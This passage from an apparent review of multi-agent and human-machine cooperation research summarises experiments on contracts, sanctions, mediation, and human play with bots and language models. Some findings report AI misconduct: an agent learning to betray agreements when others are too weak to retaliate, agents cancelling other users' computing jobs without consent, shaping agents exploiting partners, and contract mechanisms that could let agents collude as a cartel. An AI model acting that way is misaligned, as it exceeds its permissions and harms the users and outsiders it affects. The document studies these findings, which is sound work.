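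The hardest test was an agent that learned when to break agreements. It waited until the immediate gain was large and the others were too weak to retaliate. Against six sanctioning agents, it kept 99.8% of its agreements under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. Under Mutual Proposal, it betrayed others on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns, and it won 53% of the games in which it betrayed someone. Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents.

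Sanctions therefore made this agent honest as long as the others could hurt it. Punishing also hurts the punisher, so agents that keep learning may stop doing it. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was close to stable, but not fully stable. A contract with automatic payments avoids this problem because no player has to choose to punish.

These agents could exchange only fixed types of proposal. *AI Moral Enhancement* recounts that Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, combined strategic reasoning with dialogue and reached human-level play. Researchers have since turned to general-purpose language models, which can write the terms of an agreement themselves.

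### Contracts against the alternatives

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared contracts with other ways to sustain cooperation among language models. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash, all of which newer models have overtaken. The instructions told every model to maximise its own points. The models played each other in every combination, three times each, in four games:

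- the Prisoner's Dilemma;
- a three-player Public Goods game, in which the pool grows by half before the players share it;
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5 and the cheaper one gains at the other's expense;
- a Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

With repetition, the same players met again and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, partners changed every round, but players saw their new partner's recent record. One version also showed them the records of that partner's earlier partners. With mediation, players could let a mediator move for them under a published plan, such as "cooperate if everyone delegates, otherwise defect". With contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on their moves. The models themselves proposed the mediators and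 contracts and voted on which to use.

The table converts the average payoffs to a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 100 that everyone cooperates:

| Game | No mechanism | Reputation | Reputation, longer record | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 41 | 36 | 77 | 83 | 84 |
| Public Goods | 3 | 17 | 10 | 33 | 47 | 88 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 36 | 67 | 71 |
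| Trust Game | 9 | 67 | 43 | 89 | 81 | 78 |
| Average | 7 | 32 | 23 | 59 | 70 | 80 |
| Average after selection | 2 | – | – | 99 | 100 | 100 |

Contracts had the best average, mostly because of the Public Goods game. They came third in the Trust Game, where most models' proposals made cooperation an equilibrium only 50 to 67% of the time. Mediation did worse because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when delegating was better. Once a good contract is in force, a model only has to compare its own payoffs, whereas in a repeated game it has to consider how its partner will react later.

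The last row shows results from Tewolde and colleagues' simulation of a population in which successful models became more common. Contracts then lost almost all their advantage over repetition, which also led to nearly full cooperation. Contracts seem most useful in mixed groups that include weak or unpredictable agents. Capable agents that meet the same partners repeatedly may not need contracts.

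Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediation, repetition and the longer-record version of reputation can all support cooperation in equilibrium, as long as further rounds are likely enough for the mechanisms that depend on them. But defection by everyone remains an equilibrium. If a contract needs everyone's consent, a player who expects another to refuse loses nothing by also refusing.

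Contracts also divided the gains unevenly among the models, which the overall averages don't show. On the same scale, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114, more than it would have earned under full cooperation, while GPT-4o averaged 45. In the Public Goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely. Claude was sometimes too generous in these games, and a generous player can lose points under a binding contract.

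### What contracts need in practice

A contract's enforcer can punish only what it can observe. Suppose the enforcer in the Prisoner's Dilemma above detects a lone defection with probability *d*. The expected payment falls to *d* × *t*, which must still exceed 2. A payment of 3 deters defection only if *d* is above two thirds. If *d* is 40% or less, the payment must be more than the 5 points the defector earned, so the contract deters defection only if the defector has other assets that the enforcer can take.

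Agents also need terms that fit the situation. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of language models write contracts in a version of Colored Trails. To cross the board, players needed chips that only their partner had. They could promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but they broke 32% of these promises, by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

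In one type of contract, another model turned the agreement into computer-readable terms, which both players checked and the program enforced. In the other, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge model reread the negotiation each turn to decide whether the agreement covered a move. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players reached their goals in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with computer-readable contracts and 46% with ordinary-language contracts.

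Computer-readable and ordinary-language contracts each covered roughly 1.3 moves per player, so both left gaps. Players with computer-readable contracts offered about three further deals per game to fill them, while those with ordinary-language contracts offered only 1.4, often reasoning that the contract already covered what they needed. An incomplete agreement can therefore leave the parties worse off than having none if they mistake it for a complete one. Wyse and colleagues add that precise terms may work poorly in less predictable settings, where nobody can list every case in advance.

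The type of contract also affected who gained. When one player could reach its goal alone and the other could not, computer-readable contracts about moves raised the weaker player's score by 68% and left the stronger player's about the same. When contracts instead transferred points at the end, only one player was due to receive anything in 39% of cases, and stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it demands came out 7.4 points ahead on average. This is closer to what Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem predicts for a proposer that cannot be made to bargain.

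Even a contract that benefits everyone who signs it may harm people who don't. Farrell and Rabin give the example of two firms that agree to cut output, which raises their profits at their customers' expense. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could help agents collude. In their Traveler's Dilemma, the sellers "cooperate" by both charging $5 instead of $2, and the payoffs leave out the buyers, so a high score could equally be the result of a successful cartel. An enforcer could refuse to uphold such contracts, but it would have to consider the effects on people who didn't sign them.

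## What changes when people and machines share a group?

Most of the players so far have been programs, and the people have mostly played with each other. People bring their own habits and expectations to a mixed population, which contains both people and machines. They break promises that a program would keep, and they may treat a partner differently once they learn it is a machine.

A machine can be a person's partner, one member of a larger group, the organiser or manager of a group, or a delegate that acts for one person and deals with other people's delegates. Experiments with people cover all of these roles except the last, for which the main study used simulated users.

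### Partners that infer what people intend

Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, had 111 people play a cooking game modelled on Overcooked. Twenty-seven of them cooked with a planning program, 28 cooked with the same program plus theory of mind, and the other 56 cooked in pairs. Nobody could communicate. A dish was worth up to 150 points and lost one for every time step the order had waited.

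After each move by its partner, the program with theory of mind uses Bayes' rule to estimate which task the partner is trying to do, such as fetching or chopping an onion. If the program had chosen the same task and the partner is closer, it picks another.

Teams of a person and a program scored about 122 points more per kitchen when the program had theory of mind (95% confidence interval 70 to 174). Pairs of people still scored highest. Theory of mind helped teams of two programs less. Giving it to one program added 61 points if the other already had it and 27 if it did not. Unlike two order-1 agents in Battle of the Sexes, two programs with theory of mind rarely both give way, because usually only one of them is further from the task.

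The players shared a goal, so the experiment does not show how people respond to a machine that infers their motives when interests conflict. Lim and colleagues also do not report what they told players about their partner.

### Partners that talk

In a mixed-motive game, people also need to find out what the machine intends. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, compared 25 algorithms for repeated games. The best, called S++, did well with other programs but did not consistently establish cooperation with people. Crandall and colleagues suspected that it needed a way to communicate, so they built a version called S# that does the following:

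1. It works out a set of possible strategies from the rules of the game.
2. It keeps an aspiration level, the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable, and considers only strategies that could reach that level.
3. Among those, it prefers strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal.
4. It follows one strategy for several rounds, sends messages based on that strategy, and then adjusts its aspiration level to the payoff it received.

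S# has no detailed model of its partner's mind. Crandall and colleagues tested the approach in three studies with 220 people. In the last study, 66 people played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a third game without knowing whether their partner was a person. Both sides could choose from 19 ready-made messages. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

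Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did. Many people defected after establishing cooperation, which almost always lowered their payoff, and a sizeable share broke their promises. S#'s actions usually matched its messages because it generated them from the plan it was following. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had avoided these two mistakes.

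Language models can converse freely instead of choosing messages from a list. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them with GPT-5.2. Each player got 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got 0. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8.

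These payoffs make trust the main obstacle, as in the Stag Hunt. Suppose a player must choose between always defecting and cooperating until the partner defects. The expected totals are:

| | Partner cooperates until the player defects | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until the partner defects** | 150 | 68 |
| **Always defect** | 105 | 85 |

Cooperating is the better choice if the player thinks the partner is more than 27% likely to be the cooperative type, and a short conversation can make the player that confident.

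Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. A conversation before each game raised this to 84%, and one before every round raised it to 85%. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that the extra conversations added little because cooperation rarely broke down. GPT-5.2 began at least 90% of games by cooperating, and when cooperation did break down, the person had almost always defected first.

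In a fourth group, people talked to another person before every round. They cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people who talked to GPT-5.2, but the difference was only marginally significant and no longer clear in the last three games. The participants' strategies differed more. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy between people, at 40%. With GPT-5.2 it disappeared, and 40% of play fitted unconditional cooperation, compared with 15% between people. However, these strategies are hard to tell apart because so few games included a defection.

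### When people know that they face a machine

The people who played S# did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), measured the effect of knowing. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, without exchanging messages, with either another person or S++. About half learned the truth about their partner, and the rest received false information.

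People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the program and 41% with a person. Believing that the partner was a machine lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the program's advantage. The gap was not significant in the first round. It appeared in the second, whatever the partner had done, and persisted even though the program kept offering cooperation. Telling another 190 people that they would do better if they treated the program like a person made no difference.

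The program's learning may have made this worse. Its aspiration level fell further when people knew they were playing a program, because those people defected more. A lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to search for a way back to mutual cooperation.

This bias is not universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 203 people in Japan with 201 in the United States who played a Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or an AI agent. In the United States, 36% cooperated with the AI and 49% with a person, while in Japan the rates were 41% and 42%. People in both countries expected AI agents and humans to cooperate about equally often, so distrust does not explain the American gap. Some Americans seem to have been more willing to take advantage of a machine than of a person.

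Anwar and Georgalos found no such penalty, although their participants appear to have known that they were talking to an AI. Talking may have removed the penalty, or GPT-5.2's behaviour may have hidden it. GPT-5.2 was a very reliable partner, and people who cooperate equally with a reliable machine and a less reliable person may still be biased against machines. The experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues avoids this problem because it separately varies whether the partner is a machine and whether participants are told it is one.

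How a partner behaves also affects whether people cooperate. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, the odds that people cooperated were 2.5 times as high with a partner playing tit-for-tat as with one choosing at random, after accounting for whether people thought their partner was a bot.

### Fair partners and obliging ones

People do not always cooperate more when a machine is more cooperative. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with 1,152 people. Each person played ten rounds with a new partner every time and exchanged messages before each choice. The partner was either a person or a language-model agent with one of three personas. Cooperative agents tried to help the person, selfish agents pursued only their own payoff, and fair agents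 balanced both sides' interests with a slight preference for their own.

In the main version of the experiment, people knew whether their partner was a machine. They cooperated about as often with fair agents as with other people, but less with cooperative agents (by half a standard deviation) and selfish agents (by nearly one standard deviation). The pattern was the same when the experimenters did not reveal what the partner was, so knowing that the partner was a machine does not explain why people cooperated less with cooperative agents.

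People never met the same partner twice, so they could exploit cooperative agents without consequences. When asked to guess how others behaved with these agents, some participants expected exploitation and some expected cooperation in return. Those who met fair agents expected the most cooperation from others. Across all participants, expectations about others were the best predictor of a person's own choices.

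Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises, as the fair agents sometimes did. This is weak evidence for building machines that break promises, because the analysis combines all three personas. Much of the pattern may reflect the difference between cooperative and fair agents, which also differed in other ways. People broke more promises to every kind of agent, including the fair ones, than to one another.

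### One machine among several people

In a larger group, people may not be able to tell what the machine did. For *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people and one bot in each group and analysed the choices of 236 people. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared account. The game multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so a player got back 37.5 tokens for every 100 they contributed. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. The experimenters told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was a person.

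The label made no detectable difference. In a test they had not planned in advance, Mutzner and colleagues could rule out an effect on average contributions of more than 5 tokens in either direction. People's contributions mainly followed what they and the group had given in the previous round. The label also did not affect how people behaved in a Prisoner's Dilemma afterwards.

Players saw only the group's total, so they could not blame or reward the bot for its contribution. This may explain why there was no penalty here, unlike in the two-player games without talk. It may also explain why the bot's strategy made little difference, even though a bot that gives everything raises each player's payoff by 37.5 tokens per round compared with one that gives nothing. The result should not extend to groups whose members can see what each member contributed. About 19% of participants doubted the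 description of their group, but leaving them out did not change the main findings.

A bot can have more influence if it affects who interacts with whom. In 2020, Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis placed cooperative bots in networks of people. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) describes how these bots encouraged cooperators to cluster together. McKee and colleagues also tested a similar rule against a planner that learned its own rule.

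### Machines that arrange the group

McKee and colleagues put people in networks of 16. In each of 15 rounds, a player either cooperated, paying 0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour 0.10, or defected at no cost. A planner then recommended links to add or remove, and players could accept or refuse. Groups began with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%.

| Planner's recommendations | People | Cooperation in the last round |
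|---|---|---|
| None | 176 | 42.8% |
| Random changes | 208 | 57.0% |
| Separate defectors from cooperators, then link cooperators | 176 | 61.2% |
| Learned by the planner | 208 | 77.7% |

The planner, a neural network, had learned by trial and error with simulated players. It almost always recommended links between cooperators and broke links between defectors. It also linked defectors to cooperators early in the game, but less often later. Defectors therefore ended up with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators.

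This arrangement rewards defectors. For example, a defector with four cooperating neighbours gets 0.40 per round and pays nothing. A cooperator with ten neighbours, eight of whom cooperate, gets 0.80 and pays 0.50, leaving 0.30. Throughout the experiment, defectors earned on average at least as much as cooperators, yet overall cooperation rose. Money alone cannot explain this rise, and McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and a wish to conform also play a part.

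Further experiments examined why the planner worked. A simple set of rules that copied its treatment of defectors did equally well (224 participants). A planner that created a similar number of links without considering who cooperated failed (192 participants), and one that created as many links as possible did even worse (208 participants). The treatment of defectors therefore seems to matter more than the number of links. The main report does not state whether participants knew that a machine was making the recommendations.

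### Machines that control the resource

Players could refuse the planner's advice, but a manager who controls a resource can cut someone off. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies such a manager in a common-pool game for four people. The pool holds up to 200 units. In each round, the manager divides units among the players, who each decide how many to return and keep the rest. Returned units grow by 40% before they go back into the pool. If the manager hands out all 200 units, the players must return 143 to refill the pool, which leaves them about 14 each.

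Simple rules for dividing the pool work poorly. If the manager always divides it equally, a player who returns one unit adds 1.4 to the pool but gets back only a quarter of that, or 0.35. If the manager divides it in proportion to what each player returned last time, a player who returns nothing receives nothing in the next round, and so has nothing to return from then on.

The learned manager was a neural network trained to maximise the total that players kept. Unlike Borah's kings, it took nothing for itself. It was trained on virtual players, which were networks that Koster and colleagues had trained to imitate people from earlier games. In the first experiment, with 640 people, its groups kept about 150% more than groups under the proportional rule and shared it more equally, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.2 compared with nearly 0.4. All four players remained active in 55% of the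 learned manager's games that lasted to the end, and in none of those under the proportional rule.

The learned manager shared more equally when the pool was full and punished defectors when it was low. It usually excluded them for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring them back. Koster and colleagues turned this approach into a formula that they could explain to players:

share = *w* × pool/4 + (1 − *w*) × pool × (player's last return / everyone's last returns)

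where *w* = (pool/200)²². Suppose one player returned nothing in the last round and the other three returned equal amounts. The formula then gives:

| Units in the pool | Player who returned nothing | Each other player |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 190 | 15.4 | 58.2 |
| 180 | 4.4 | 58.5 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 33.3 |

In a second experiment, players kept about as much under this formula as under the learned manager, and shared it more equally. A retrained manager later produced a somewhat higher total than the formula, but again with more inequality.

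Players clearly preferred the formula. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and more of them wanted to play with it again. But Koster and colleagues had explained to players how the formula worked, while telling them only that the learned manager aimed to earn everyone as much as possible. Players may therefore have preferred the formula because it was fairer or because it was better explained.

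The instructions referred only to a "manager", so these results do not show whether people would accept a manager they knew to be a machine. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reported in 2023 that people found agents with an internal hierarchy more fluent and trustworthy. But that hierarchy is inside a single agent and gives it no rank over a person, so their study does not answer the question either.

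### Machines that act for different people

People increasingly give tasks to agents that must share resources with other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams in which each user has their own agent with a single agent that serves everyone, using five models and 77 scenarios. Scripts or Claude models played the users, so no people took part.

The scenarios involved a limited computing budget, a queue for software changes before a deadline, a fully booked clinic and group bookings for meals or trips. In the computing scenario, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens, the units of text a model produces, but the budget was 100 million. The table gives scores for teams that could exchange messages and for a single agent. The computing and software scores are percentages of the best possible value. The clinic score is how often an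 urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost one got another.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent each | Opus 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Software queue | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

In the group bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent fulfilled it about twice as often as a team did.

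The causes differed between tasks. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams never acted. When teams grew from four to sixteen users, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, many agents should have moved a routine appointment but instead offered patients a later date or other advice. In the group bookings, agents often finalised an order before reading their messages. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but had seen it in only 47 to 67% of cases.

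Opus 5 teams in the clinic succeeded more often without direct messages (81% of cases) than with them (69.5%), perhaps because they could still read shared notes about patients.

The remedies also depended on the task. In the computing-budget task, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and ranked everyone's jobs by value. Teams serving four or eight users then outperformed the single agent. In the group bookings, however, letting only a lead place the order was no better than rerunning the task. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, while rerunning the task rescued 46%. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5 teams to 95.3% and Sonnet 5 teams to 91.8%, both above the single agent.

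A group can score higher while one of its users is worse off. In the computing budget task, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, but the score doesn't measure how the owner of a cancelled job would feel. Real users might also refuse to give one shared agent their private information, or try to influence its priorities.

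People who deal with someone else's delegate may also react to it. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* examines how people respond when language models make social decisions. Anwar and Georgalos cite it as one of several studies in which cooperation fell once people knew they were facing an AI.

### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

Experiments with large groups of people are slow and expensive, so many researchers simulate the people. The virtual players that Koster and colleagues trained are among the best tested. They closely matched real participants on total payoffs, inequality and how long the pool lasted. They also predicted how people would respond to the explainable formula, although none of their training data came from games that used it. McKee and colleagues used simpler simulated players, but fitted them to human choices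 and then tested the resulting planner on people.

Other simulations of mixed populations contain no human participants:

- *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024) places one learning agent among simulated players designed to behave like people who cooperate when others do.
- *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains a planner to divide resources across a large simulated network.
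- *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) runs 108 games with ten agents each, in which up to two "anchor" agents play with ordinary language-model agents.

These simulations can show what follows from their assumptions, but not whether people would behave that way. Language models in particular are a doubtful substitute for people. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in networks with fixed links. People in such networks respond to whether the ratio of cooperation's benefit to its cost exceeds their number of neighbours. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whether or not the ratio exceeded that number. Newer models may behave more like people, but researchers would have to check this for each model and game.

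### Which machine results have people tested?

Few of the mechanisms that work among machines have had a direct test in mixed groups:

| Result among machines | Evidence with people |
|---|---|
| Inferring a partner's intentions improves coordination | Lim and colleagues found the same in teams of a person and a program |
| Theory of mind changes who gains in a negotiation | Students bargained with agents of different orders, but their scores only partly matched the simulations |
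| Talk supports cooperation in repeated games | Crandall and colleagues and Anwar and Georgalos found large effects between people and machines |
| Equal agents form a hierarchy that prevents fights | People formed hierarchies with each other in a contest game, without machines |
| A leader with unlimited access empties the commons | Human kings took a large share in a one-round game, without machines |
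| Elected leaders and binding contracts raise group payoffs | The language-model experiments on both included no people |
| Shaping agents exploit simpler learners | The shaping experiments described earlier included no people |

The last gap matters because a shaping agent can win its partner's cooperation and then exploit that partner, as Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper did. Someone who cooperates unconditionally with a machine, as many of Anwar and Georgalos's participants seemed to do, would be easy to exploit this way. Press and Dyson's remedy, holding out for a larger share, works only if people are willing to punish. But when partners defected, Anwar and Georgalos's participants carried out only about half of their threats to punish them.
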